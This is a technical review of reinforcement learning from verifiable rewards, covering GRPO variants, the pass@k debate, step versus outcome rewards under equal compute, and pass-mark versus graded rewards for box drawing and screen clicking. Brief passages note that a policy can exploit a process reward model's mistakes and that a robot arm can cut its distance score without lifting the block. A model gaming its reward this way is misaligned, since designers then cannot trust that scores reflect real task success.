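Failed attempts also contain information, although GRPO ignores it when a whole group fails. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adds the wrong answers from such a group to the prompt, with an instruction to avoid them. If the earlier answers ran past the length limit, the new prompt also includes an instruction to be more concise. The model then makes another group of attempts. Any correct solutions replace some of the failures, and training makes them more probable for the original prompt, without the hint. For Qwen3-8B-Base,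 this raised average single-attempt accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 5.0 points over GRPO. It also scored 7.3 points higher than making extra attempts without hints, so the extra computation does not explain the gain.

Guo and colleagues revise the failed reasoning. They keep the model fixed and adjust the numerical representation of the first 80% of a failed attempt to make the known correct answer more likely and the original wrong ending less likely. The model continues from the revised text, and a continuation that reaches the correct answer becomes a training example. The adjusted numbers could simply encode the answer, so the method keeps them within the range spanned by real tokens.

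They tested this on the problems that each model had failed 32 times. With groups of eight, adding revised attempts to GRPO raised average single-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks from 14.7% to 18.1% for the smaller model and from 19.4% to 22.6% for the larger one. Doubling the group size without revision gave nearly nine-tenths of that gain for the smaller model and half for the larger one. Neither method checks the reasoning in a recovered solution, so both can reinforce a faulty argument that happens to end in the right number.

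### Does training add ability or concentrate it?

All these methods aim to teach a model something it could not do before, but some researchers doubt that training on a verifier's results usually does this. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training. As Sun and colleagues describe the result, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up with or overtook them when both had many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can solve.

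Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the success rate on one to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 5% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one.

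Results at large values of k need careful interpretation in mathematics, because a model can guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of finding the right answer at least once in 256 attempts. A base model with more varied wrong answers can score higher this way without reasoning any better.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) found in *F-GRPO* that the number of attempts per prompt during training (the group size) affects whether the trained model falls behind. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with several group sizes and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks and three other tasks. Their table also includes their own method, F-GRPO.

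| Model | Mathematics, pass@1 | Mathematics, pass@256 | Other tasks, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.9% | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 67.3% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 55.9% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 61.7% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% | 63.3% |

With groups of eight, GRPO reproduced the pattern that Yue and colleagues reported. With groups of two, however, the trained model beat the base model on mathematics at both one attempt and 256. Training on binary rewards therefore does not always lower pass@256. On the other tasks, every trained model in the table scored below the base model at 256 attempts.

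To explain why medium-sized groups do worst, Plyusov and colleagues calculate how often an update overlooks a rare solution. Let p be the success rate on a problem, and let τ be the probability of solving it by one rare method. A group of N attempts updates the model without including that method with probability

(1 − τ)^N − (p − τ)^N − (1 − p)^N

The first term is the chance that no attempt uses the rare method. The other two subtract the chances that every attempt succeeds by a common method or that every attempt fails, because those groups produce no update. If p is 0.5 and τ is 0.05, the result is 45% for groups of 2, 66% for groups of 8 and 19% for groups of 32. Small groups often produce no update, and large ones usually include the rare method. A medium-sized group often reinforces only the common methods, and since probabilities must sum to 1, the rare method can become less likely.

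A rare correct solution can also lose probability without any sampling error. Suppose many different wrong answers share the other half of the probability in this example, and a single common solution has 0.45. With exact gradients and one parameter per answer, the common solution's parameter rises at a rate of 0.225 and the rare one's at 0.025. The rare solution loses probability because its rate is below the probability-weighted average of all the rates, which is about 0.10. Larger groups reduce sampling error but cannot remove this effect.

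F-GRPO reduces the weight of groups in which the model mostly succeeds. It multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the share of correct answers and γ is usually 0.5. A group with seven correct answers out of eight gets a weight of 0.35, and a group with one gets 0.94. With groups of eight, this weighting raised pass@256 on mathematics by 6.2 points, to about the same level as GRPO with groups of 32, using a quarter as many samples.

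A comparison run with a lower learning rate recovered 5.1 of those 6.2 points, so most of the gain on mathematics may come from changing the model less. On the other tasks, the lower learning rate recovered only 2.0 of 7.4 points, which suggests that the choice of which groups to weaken matters there. The method also improved pass@256 on average when adapted to two related algorithms and when tested on two more models.

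Losing variety among the correct answers to a problem does not by itself lower pass@k. Plyusov and colleagues ruled out this variety as a factor by training a model on mazes with only one accepted path each. Pass@k still fell during training, so the model must have become less able to solve some mazes as it improved on others. F-GRPO reduced this drop in pass@k too.

On the other side of the dispute, *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which Sun and colleagues cite, reported that longer training could extend what a model can solve. The evidence came from tasks the base model did poorly on, including puzzles built from letters on a grid. Sun and colleagues point out that results like this often come from large mixed training sets, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned and from which examples.

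Their Manufactoria puzzles avoid that problem. The base model failed all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate is unlikely to have been above about one in 4,000, and the trained model solved the whole test set. A language model gives almost every possible text some probability, so a defender of the limit could say that the base model could already produce the right programs, but by that definition no training could ever add an ability. In practice, a user would need thousands of attempts to get one solution from the base model, if it came at all.

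Training began with partial credit, so this result does not show what a binary reward can do alone. The graph experiment is more direct evidence because Prakash and Buvanesh used only final rewards. Their model went from finding no correct paths to solving most of the large star graphs once the training set included smaller ones.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a model can combine abilities it learned from a binary reward. They trained a model to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball, with separate sets of problems for features such as gravity or a moving container. The model then solved 60–70% of problems that combined two features it had trained on only separately, compared with almost none before training. They suggest that code makes combining skills easier, because a program can join two simulation routines without a new idea. On problems that required a different approach,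 such as finding starting conditions that make the ball repeat its path exactly, the success rate stayed near zero.

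## Experiments that compare rewarding steps with rewarding only the outcome

Rewarding each step of an answer gives an agent more feedback than a single reward at the end, but producing the step rewards can take more resources than the rest of the training. The result of a comparison therefore depends on whether researchers give both methods the same number of updates, the same amount of computation or the same number of attempts.

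### How step rewards are made

People can label the steps, as annotators did for Uesato and colleagues and for Lightman and colleagues, but during reinforcement learning the policy keeps writing new steps that nobody has labelled. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a process reward model, to score any step. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that such a model can be biased or miscalibrated, and that a policy can learn to exploit its mistakes.

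Repeated continuation, which VinePPO used on the star graphs, requires only a way to check final answers, not step labels. If one of four continuations succeeds from the point before a step and three of four succeed from the point after it, the step's credit is the difference, 0.5. In some environments, a program can also check progress directly. For example, a proof checker can report how many goals remain.

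The early comparisons did not settle which kind of reward trains a better policy. Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on steps and feedback on outcomes led to similar rates of wrong final answers, although reliable reasoning required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. Lightman and colleagues found that a process reward model was better than an outcome-based one at picking correct solutions from many samples. They kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed, so they did not test which reward trains a better policy.

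### Equal updates and equal compute

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compute it takes to continue partial answers repeatedly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems, and compared ordinary GRPO with a version that added step rewards. To calculate the step rewards, they cut each answer at five points and had the model continue four times from each cut.

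After the same number of updates, the model with step rewards was 1.5 percentage points more accurate. But generating four continuations from each of five evenly spaced cuts in an answer takes about as many tokens as ten more full answers. Continuations made up 91% of the tokens the model generated. With a budget of 12.25 million tokens, GRPO made 584 updates with outcome rewards alone and 50 with step rewards. The step-reward model finished 14.3 percentage points behind over five random seeds, and 14.9 points behind over twelve new ones.

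Token counts overstate how long the continuations take, because a GPU can generate many of them at once and never has to train on them. At equal training time, the gap was 7.8 points. Singh and colleagues also tried using fewer continuations, and using a critic that predicts the chance of success from the model's internal state without generating anything. The table shows each method's accuracy minus that of outcome-only GRPO, in percentage points.

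| Step reward | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| Four continuations per cut | −14.9 | −7.8 |
| Two continuations per cut | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation per cut | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Critic, credit for each change in predicted success | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Critic, prediction used as a baseline | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The equal-time comparisons stop when the faster method has used up its token budget, which is early in training for the methods with continuations. In a longer study, these methods ran for as long as outcome-only GRPO needed to use its token budget. The version with four continuations still trailed by 3.3 points, and the version with one trailed by 1.1, a difference too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The longer study also raised the limit on answer length from 380 tokens to 768. The earlier limit had truncated 73% of the model's initial answers, so in those runs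 the model partly learned to finish within the limit.

The VinePPO paper reported the opposite result. According to Singh and colleagues, VinePPO beat GRPO and reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time, using nine continuations at every reasoning step and models already fine-tuned on the task. Singh and colleagues adapted the method without reproducing that setup, and they measured the computation that step rewards require only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. Their results are strong evidence that comparing methods by number of updates understates this computation, but they do not rule out a gain from VinePPO's original design.

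They also found a better use for some of the compute. Before each update, a critic predicted the model's success rate on 24 candidate problems, and training mostly used the problems with predicted rates closest to one half. This raised accuracy by 0.8 points on the same model and by 1.7 on a smaller one with the same number of tokens. Even this gain came partly from faster learning, since ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of it.

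### Why a better gradient did not give a better model

In a separate study, Singh and colleagues ran both methods for 32 updates, regardless of the resources each used, and compared 14 pairs of runs with matching seeds. When the step reward had a low weight, accuracy was equivalent to that of outcome-only GRPO within a margin of 3 points, which rules out a larger difference in either direction but not a smaller one. Outcome-only training had raised accuracy by only 5.6 points, so a gain within that margin could still be useful, including the 1.5 points seen in the other study.

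Over eight paired comparisons, a step reward with a high weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points relative to outcome-only training. In 43 runs on a 7-billion-parameter model, no step-reward configuration beat the average gain from outcome rewards. Step rewards beat that average only in pilot runs on another model, Phi-4, each with a single seed.

These failures are surprising because the step reward had passed a test of its gradient. Singh and colleagues had separately estimated the direction that would raise expected accuracy fastest and compared it with the part of the step-reward update that no reweighting of whole answers could produce. The average cosine between the two was 0.84, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When they shuffled the rewards among the steps of each answer, the cosine fell to about zero.

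In the runs with a high weight, accuracy fell from 25% to 12% even though the update stayed closely aligned with the estimated gradient. Alignment does not determine how far an update moves the policy, and in these runs the policy's divergence from the starting model grew to about 30 times that of the low-weight runs. Its outputs also became more random. Singh and colleagues interpret this as a sign of over-optimising the step reward, though they did not isolate the cause.

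The gradient test also describes only one small step from one policy, but training takes many steps and the policy changes after each. A more detailed version of the test accounts for noise as well as direction. By this measure, a step-reward update was 1.56 times as efficient as an outcome-only one, but only 0.145 times as efficient per token. Singh and colleagues used such ratings to predict accuracy during training, and the predictions averaged 0.8 to 1.8 points too high for each of the five rewards in the table. The test correctly ranked the versions with one, two and four continuations, but the prediction errors were as large as the gains a designer would hope to find.

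Extra continuations did little to improve the updates, because random variation among them contributed only about 4% of the average squared size of an update. The rest would remain even if the method scored every step perfectly, so using one continuation instead of four saved many tokens with little loss.

### Progress rewards when every attempt fails

GRPO makes no update from a group in which every attempt fails, and a reward for partial progress can fill this gap. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, write the reward for an attempt as R = O + βΦ, where O is the outcome, Φ measures progress and β sets its weight. The variance of the reward within a group is then

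Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

If every attempt fails, O is the same for all of them and only β² Var(Φ) remains. The group can therefore produce an update if some attempts made more progress than others.

Li and Shi compared outcome rewards with a rule-based progress reward on an artificial task in which an agent had to complete four stages of work on files. The progress reward gave credit when an action met a requirement and a penalty when the agent broke a rule, for instance by overwriting a file it had not read. Before training, Qwen3-4B succeeded about 8% of the time. With outcome rewards alone, 65% of training iterations produced no update, averaged over three seeds. The progress reward reduced this to 8%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards uninformative groups and samples replacements, reduced it only to 54% and generated 5.6 times as many attempts as it used.

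The agent also became competent in fewer attempts with the progress reward. Unlike repeated continuation, this reward required no extra text from the model, because a program checked actions the agent was already taking.

Progress rewards helped less on real theorems, where the 4-billion-parameter model earned credit whenever it reduced the number of goals left to prove. With these rewards, it reached 90% success after 4.4 iterations on average, compared with 7.0 for outcome-only training, but both versions ended at 100%. With a larger model, three of five outcome-only runs became unstable, while all five runs with progress rewards succeeded. A slower optimizer made outcome-only training stable, but training then took about 19 iterations instead of 5.

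Li and Shi say that an earlier single run showed a 2.4-fold speed-up, but that the effect reversed when they repeated the run. Their five-seed results are more reliable, but they still come from small, controlled tasks. Li works at Pine AI, which makes agents for phone calls and customer service. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under Li and Shi's direction.

### Milestones that the agent never reaches

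A progress reward does nothing if every attempt makes the same progress. Li and Shi studied 48 software bugs, where a natural measure of progress is the share of failing tests that the agent gets to pass. Two-thirds of the bugs had only one failing test, so this share could only be zero or one, just like the outcome reward. On the others, a model with 30 billion parameters made 156 attempts and never made a failing test pass. Partial credit would have taught it nothing, although a similar reward had helped the model begin learning to solve the Manufactoria puzzles.

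Another task had a hidden requirement that the agent read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even when the prompt stated the rule. Outcome rewards produced no updates. The progress reward produced updates in about a quarter of iterations, but the success rate stayed at zero because none of those updates rewarded the missing step. One automatically written demonstration was enough for the agent to learn the task perfectly.

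A designer can check for this before training by sampling attempts from the starting model and measuring whether their progress scores differ. As the hidden requirement shows, that check is not sufficient, because the scores must also vary on a milestone that the agent is missing.

### Learning step rewards from past successes

Robots can learn a step reward from their own earlier attempts. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, sort these attempts into successes and failures, and train a classifier to tell which group a given state and action came from. The robot receives the outcome reward plus

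λ · log[f / (1 − f)]

where f is the classifier's estimate that the state and action came from a success, and λ sets the strength of the bonus. With equal weight on the two groups, a movement three times as common in successes as in failures has f = 0.75 and earns a bonus of about 1.1λ. Movements typical of failures earn a negative amount. The method limits the size of the bonus and updates the classifier as new attempts come in.

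Tsao and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment, a policy that maximises this reward also maximises the outcome reward. They argue that if an action in some state has led to success before, success from there must still be possible. The proof uses exact counts of past visits instead of a trained classifier, and it does not cover environments with random events. The result does not conflict with the theorem on potential-based shaping, because the bonus comes from data about the environment where the robot uses it.

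In simulation, π0, a pretrained robot model, was fine-tuned on four tasks that it initially completed 10–30% of the time. With the step reward, it reached 90% success in about half as many environment steps as with outcome rewards alone. On a real arm, a smaller pretrained policy trained with the step reward exceeded 80% success on three tasks: moving a toy corn cob into a pot, opening a drawer and covering a knife with a cloth. With outcome rewards alone, it failed to improve on the corn and drawer tasks. Each point on the real-arm learning curves comes from only 20 trials, but the step reward also did better on 19 other tasks in simulation, where results were averaged over three seeds.

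These comparisons count robot movements rather than computation, which is sensible for a physical robot because training a classifier takes far fewer resources than running an arm for hours. The method needs examples of success, which came from the pretrained policy or from human demonstrations, so it cannot help a robot that has neither.

### Process reward models on a fixed budget

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, compared four reward systems for mathematics in 108 runs of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model at three compute budgets. The first reward was binary. The second added credit for formatting, and the third gave partial credit for numerically close answers. Only the fourth included a score for the process, estimated with a low-compute substitute for a process reward model. Another 27 runs used a real 7-billion-parameter process reward model.

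The best model from each system solved between 69.8% and 71.4% of 500 test problems. The real process reward model did best, but it beat the binary reward by only 0.6 points, or three problems, which is less than the sampling error of about two points on a test of this size. The process reward model also used part of the compute budget. In the runs that scored highest on their own rewards, policy updates took about 44% of the compute with the process reward model and 72% with the binary reward.

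The design should have favoured step scores, because each group contained only two answers, and on average at most half of such groups have one right and one wrong answer. Even so, step scores brought no measurable gain. Wilhelm and Kao used few seeds and do not claim that any of the systems is best.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports a much larger difference. A small language model started at 33.1% on GSM8K and reached 53.8% with outcome rewards and 63.7% with process rewards. A mixture with 90% of the weight on process rewards reached 61.1%, and an even mixture reached 57.4%. But with only 10% on process rewards, accuracy was 49.3%, lower than with outcome rewards alone. It is hard to see why adding a little process reward would lower accuracy, so differences of four or five points may be partly noise, though the ten-point gap between process and outcome rewards is less likely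 to be.

### Testing the pattern

These results suggest that step rewards help most when success is rare and the milestones are reachable and aligned with success. For alignment, *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) requires that any action leading to the highest total of later step rewards also lead to the best expected outcome. This condition allows individual scores to be misleading, as long as the totals favour the right actions.

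In another experiment by Li and Shi, a model could reach the milestones, but they were too weakly connected to success to help. The model was trained on software bugs it could not fix, and step rewards gave it credit for running tests and making edits. With outcome rewards, it took about 1.5 productive actions per attempt throughout training. With step rewards, this rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another, partly because those actions were directly rewarded, but the model still fixed essentially no bugs. The helper models' credit for progress on the star graphs had not led to success either.

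Step rewards seem more useful when success is rare, but they can also help when it isn't. π0 completed its tasks 10–30% of the time before training, and the small GSM8K model already solved a third of its problems. The model in the main experiment by Singh and colleagues started at a similar level, about 21% accuracy on a large set of MATH test problems, but there step rewards did not help enough to justify the extra tokens. The time and computation that step rewards require or save explain much of the difference. A classifier that saves hours of robot time can be worthwhile even if it improves each update only modestly, while continuations that multiply the number of tokens by eleven have to improve each update a great deal.

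No experiment described here changes rarity, reachability and alignment one at a time. Li and Shi tried to measure how the benefit of step rewards varies with model size and difficulty, but most of their small training runs fell to zero success whether they rewarded steps or only the outcome. The evidence for the pattern therefore comes mainly from comparing studies that used different tasks, models and training methods.

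Outcome-only training may also fail because of the update rule rather than the reward. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained small networks to reverse sequences of ten binary symbols, rewarding them only when the whole sequence was right. A random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. At the end of training, GRPO got 50.4% of sequences wrong. Kaddour's method first calculates how probable each sampled answer should become, then trains the policy to match those probabilities. It got 7.4% wrong with the same reward and number of attempts. A step reward that beats GRPO on such a task may be compensating for a weakness that a better update rule could remove.

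## What is lost when a graded quantity is cut at a pass mark

Step rewards provide more information about what happens during an attempt. A designer can also lose information about the final result by measuring it on a fine scale but recording only whether it passed, as with the 5 cm rule for the robot arm.

### What a pass rate rewards

Suppose the scores of a policy's rollouts follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation, or spread, s. If a rollout passes when its score exceeds a threshold t, the success rate is

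p = Φ((m − t) / s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The table uses a threshold of 0.8.

| Mean score | Spread | Success rate | Chance of a score below 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 15.9% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 84.1% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 97.7% | under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 99.9% | under 0.01% |

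With a pass mark of 0.8, a score of 0.79 earns the same reward as a score of 0.10, so a policy whose average is below the mark can succeed more often by making its scores more variable. Doubling the spread from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the success rate as much as improving the average from 0.6 to 0.7. It also makes very bad results about fifty times as common, and the reward does not distinguish these from near misses. The extra spread may be useful to someone who can generate many designs and keep the best, but it is a problem for a robot carrying glass, which gets only one try.

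When a policy's average score is above the threshold, making its scores more consistent raises its success rate. For a policy that averages 0.9, halving the spread raises the rate from 84.1% to 97.7%. Better work then earns little extra reward, since raising the average to 0.95 adds only about two percentage points.

A policy still has some reason to aim higher than the pass mark, because a margin protects it against variation in its results. Once the margin is several times the spread of those results, the policy has little reason to widen it. If the task is to place a block inside a circle of 5 cm radius, an imprecise robot arm should aim for the centre, but an arm accurate to within a millimetre gains almost nothing by aiming for the centre rather than a point 4 cm from it.

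### How much information the cut removes

Researchers often split patients or survey respondents into "high" and "low" groups before analysing them, and statisticians have warned against this for decades. In *The Cost of Dichotomization* (1983), the psychologist Jacob Cohen showed that splitting a normally distributed variable at its average reduces its correlation with another variable by about a fifth. In *The Cost of Dichotomising Continuous Variables* (2006), Altman and Royston warned medical researchers that a split at the median loses about as much statistical power as throwing away a third of the data. It also treats two people on either side of the cut as very different, even if their measurements are almost equal.

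The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has to find out whether some small habit raises its average score. For normal scores with a known spread, a verdict retains this share of the information about the average:

φ(z)² / (p(1 − p)), with z = (m − t)/s

where φ is the height of the normal curve. The share is 64% when half of the rollouts pass, 44% when 15.9% pass and 13% when 2.3% pass. The agent would therefore need about 1.6, 2.3 or 7.6 times as many rollouts to learn as much as it would from the scores themselves. A pass mark costs relatively little near the middle of the agent's current scores and a lot in the tail.

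This calculation assumes that the score measures what the designer wants. A medical researcher can usually assume this about blood pressure, but a designer who scores a robot arm by its distance from a block has less reason to, because the arm can reduce that distance without lifting the block.

### Cutting box overlap at 0.5 and 0.75

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* provides the most direct test of a reward cut at a pass mark. In its task, a network draws a box around an object in a photograph. The score is the overlap between this box and the correct one, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes 100 pixels square are offset sideways by 20 pixels, their overlap is 0.67. If they are offset by 5 pixels, it is 0.90.

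The paper's method, TailRL, treats a graded reward as a collection of pass marks. For each threshold τ between 0 and 1, let p(τ) be the probability that a rollout scores above it. The expected reward is the average of p(τ) over all thresholds. TailRL maximises the average of log p(τ) instead:

J = ∫₀¹ log p(τ) dτ

Suppose a policy is tested against many evenly spaced reward thresholds, with a fresh rollout for each, and passes only if every rollout meets its own threshold. TailRL maximises the log-probability of passing, divided by the number of thresholds. With a 0/1 reward, the probability of meeting each threshold is the same, so the method becomes MaxRL, the maximum likelihood method described earlier.

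At each threshold, TailRL divides one unit of credit equally among the rollouts in a group that clear it. Suppose four rollouts score 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. All four clear the thresholds up to 0.2, so each receives 0.2/4 = 0.05. Three clear those from 0.2 to 0.5 and receive 0.10 each, two clear those from 0.5 to 0.6 and receive 0.05 each, and only the best rollout clears the rest, which adds 0.30 to its credit. The totals are 0.05, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.50. After subtracting their average, the advantages are about −0.18, −0.08, −0.03 and 0.28. A plain policy gradient that subtracts the average reward would give −0.35, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.35, so it would reinforce the rollout that scored 0.6, while TailRL slightly discourages it.

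To test the effect of cutting the reward at a pass mark, the researchers trained one network on the overlap itself and two others on whether the overlap exceeded 0.5 or 0.75. The last two both used MaxRL, so they differ only in their reward. The table gives the approximate share of images on which each network's most probable box met each of three standards.

| Reward in training | Overlap above 0.5 | Overlap above 0.75 | Overlap above 0.9 |
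|---|---|---|---|
| Graded overlap | 78% | 63% | 39% |
| Pass mark at 0.75 | 78% | 63% | 24% |
| Pass mark at 0.5 | 78% | 30% | 2% |

Agents trained with a pass mark did as well as those trained with the graded reward when tested at that mark or any lower one, and did worse only at higher ones. This is as expected, because a pass/fail reward gives an agent no reason to improve a box that already passes. Drawing more boxes per image during training did not close the gap, because a pass mark of 0.5 gives the same reward to an overlap of 0.6 as to one of 0.95.

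Networks trained with the strict pass mark did no worse at the lenient standard than networks trained with the lenient one. A designer who needs a pass mark might therefore prefer a strict one, provided the agent can reach it often enough to learn. The networks in this test started from a pretrained image model, and the log objective gave extra weight to rare successes.

Grading the reward did not guarantee good results either. GRPO and RLOO received the same graded overlap reward and drew 1,024 boxes per image, but they did worse than TailRL with 16. The gap was widest for very small objects and those that nearly filled the picture, where TailRL reached an average overlap of 0.49 and the others about 0.30. At the 0.5 overlap threshold, a binary reward with a suitable objective therefore beat a graded reward with a standard objective.

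### Raising the bar until success is rare

A strict pass mark becomes a problem when the agent seldom meets it. In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to work out a user's taste in films. The model spends several turns asking which of two films the user prefers, and it estimates a hidden list of numbers that describes those preferences. It earns a reward of 1 if the cosine similarity between its estimate and the true list exceeds a threshold. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and its maximum is 1.

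The researchers trained the model with PPO at four thresholds. They also tested their own method, T³, which ends a training rollout early when the agent's questions stop bringing it closer to the answer.

| Threshold | PPO | PPO with T³ | Normal curve fitted to PPO's first three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 55.3% | 63.0% | 55% |
| 0.88 | 42.0% | 49.0% | 42% |
| 0.90 | 33.7% | 37.7% | 34% |
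| 0.95 | 4.3% | 3.7% | 16% |

The score appears to count successes at the same threshold as the reward, so part of the fall from 55.3% to 4.3% must come from stricter marking rather than worse training. The last column allows a rough estimate of how much. If training produced equally good estimates at every threshold, with similarities averaging 0.862 and a spread of 0.09, the success rates at the three lower thresholds would match the observed ones almost exactly. So there is no sign that training got worse between 0.85 and 0.90.

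At 0.95, the same curve predicts 16%, about four times the observed rate. The curve is unreliable there because it extends past the maximum similarity of 1, but the difference is consistent with Zou and colleagues' explanation that successes became too rare for PPO to learn from. T³ helped at the three lower thresholds but made no useful difference at 0.95, as expected if there was little signal to preserve. Scoring all four models at a common threshold would separate the two effects, and reporting their average similarity would separate them even better.

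Zou and colleagues also warn against thresholds that are too low. With a threshold below about 0.80, nearly every estimate earned a reward, so the reward barely distinguished good estimates from mediocre ones. They chose 0.88 for their main experiments.

### Hitting a button on a screen

Software agents that operate a computer have to click on the right part of the screen. Given a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the settings menu", a model outputs a position. The natural test is whether this position lies inside the target, and many systems use the result as the reward. A click one pixel outside a button then gets the same reward as a click on the far side of the screen.

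Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, replaced this verdict with a graded one. Their model predicts a box, and one part of the reward falls smoothly as the centre of that box moves away from the centre of the target:

reward = exp(−½ [(dx/σx)² + (dy/σy)²])

Here dx and dy are the horizontal and vertical distances, and σx and σy are half the target's width and height. A prediction on the middle of the left or right edge earns 0.61, and one a pixel further out earns almost the same. A second part of the reward measures how well the predicted box matches the target in position and size.

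A 7-billion-parameter model was trained with several versions of the reward and tested on ScreenSpot-v2, a benchmark of mobile, desktop and web screens. The test scores each answer as either a hit or a miss, whichever reward was used in training.

| Reward in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 88.8% |
| Hit or miss | 87.4% |
| Overlap above 0.5, pass or fail | 85.8% |
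| Graded inside the target, zero outside | 88.4% |
| Graded everywhere, same width for all targets | 87.8% |
| Graded everywhere, centre distance only | 92.1% |
| Graded everywhere, both parts | 93.3% |

Most of the improvement came from grading the misses. Grading only the hits and giving every miss zero scored only one point higher than a hit-or-miss reward, while grading the misses too added nearly five more points. The graded reward still ranks the eight sampled predictions for an instruction when all of them miss.

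Tang and colleagues exaggerate when they describe their reward as informative at every position on the screen. For a prediction three target widths away, the centre-distance part is about 0.00000002. The second part decays more slowly and is still about 0.01 at that distance if the predicted box has the right size, but a model that predicts the wrong corner of the screen for a small icon receives almost no reward from either part.

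The hit-or-miss result is also suspiciously poor, since the table shows that training with this reward left the model slightly worse than before. Other teams have improved smaller models considerably with hit-or-miss rewards. *UI-AGILE* (Lian, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model scored 80.7% on the same benchmark before training, and that two models other groups trained from it with hit-or-miss rewards scored 85.2% and 88.7%. The 7-billion-parameter model may have had less left to learn from this signal, or Tang and colleagues may have tuned their settings for the graded reward. Their results show a benefit from grading, but it might be smaller against a stronger baseline.

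Lian and colleagues chose a reward that grades only hits. A click outside the target earns 0, while a click inside earns 1 plus a bonus of up to 1 that shrinks from the centre towards the edges. Their 3-billion-parameter model was 10% more accurate with the bonus than without it on ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder benchmark of high-resolution professional software, and slightly more accurate on ScreenSpot-v2. The paper states other gains as relative percentages, so 10% probably means about 3.4 points for a model that reached 37.9%.

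They dealt with misses differently. In the first pass through their training data, between 19% and 38% of the examples would have produced no hit in any sampled response. For these examples, the program cropped the screenshot to a smaller region that still contained the target, and the model tried again. Cropping improved accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 12.4%, slightly more than the bonus did. With both, their 7-billion-parameter model reached 92.1% on ScreenSpot-v2, close to Tang and colleagues' result, although the two projects used different training data. An agent that misses every time needs some signal, but whether the designer grades the misses or makes hits more common seems to matter less.

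TailRL was also tested on clicking, but every method received the same graded reward, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of cutting that reward at a pass mark. With one attempt per instruction, models trained with TailRL and RLOO were about equally accurate on ScreenSpot-Pro. With repeated attempts, the smaller of two models needed 8 after TailRL training to match what it achieved with 1,024 after RLOO training, and the larger needed 4. Each result comes from a single training run.

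The shape of a graded reward can vary unintentionally. The clicking reward in that experiment came from an earlier system, SE-GUI, whose paper gives the distance term as (1 − d)², where d is the distance as a share of the largest possible one. The released code instead computes 1 − d². A click that is off by 5% of the largest possible distance loses about 0.10 under the published formula and 0.0025 under the code. A hit-or-miss reward can't have this kind of discrepancy because it doesn't grade misses by distance.

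### When grading hardly helps

A smooth reward with the wrong scale can be almost as uninformative as a pass mark. In Tang and colleagues' table, a graded reward that gave every target the same tolerance, from a tiny icon to a full-screen panel, reached 87.8% accuracy, barely better than a hit-or-miss reward. Scaling the tolerance to the size of the target raised accuracy to 93.3%.

Scoring written answers raises a similar difficulty. Exact match gives 1 if an answer is identical to the reference answer, usually ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and 0 otherwise. The F1 score, a common graded alternative, measures word overlap by combining the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Marie Curie", the correct answer "Marie Skłodowska Curie" scores 0 on exact match and 0.8 on F1. But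 F1 also gives half the full reward to the wrong answer "Pierre Curie".

An overlap score also depends heavily on whether it counts words or characters. In another task from Zou and colleagues, a model asks yes-or-no questions about a strange situation and then writes an explanation. After GRPO training, its explanations scored 36 out of 100 for word overlap and 84 for character overlap. Most English sentences use the same common letters, so a high character score is weak evidence that two explanations agree. When the reference answer is short and unambiguous, as in arithmetic, exact match avoids these problems and partial credit adds little.

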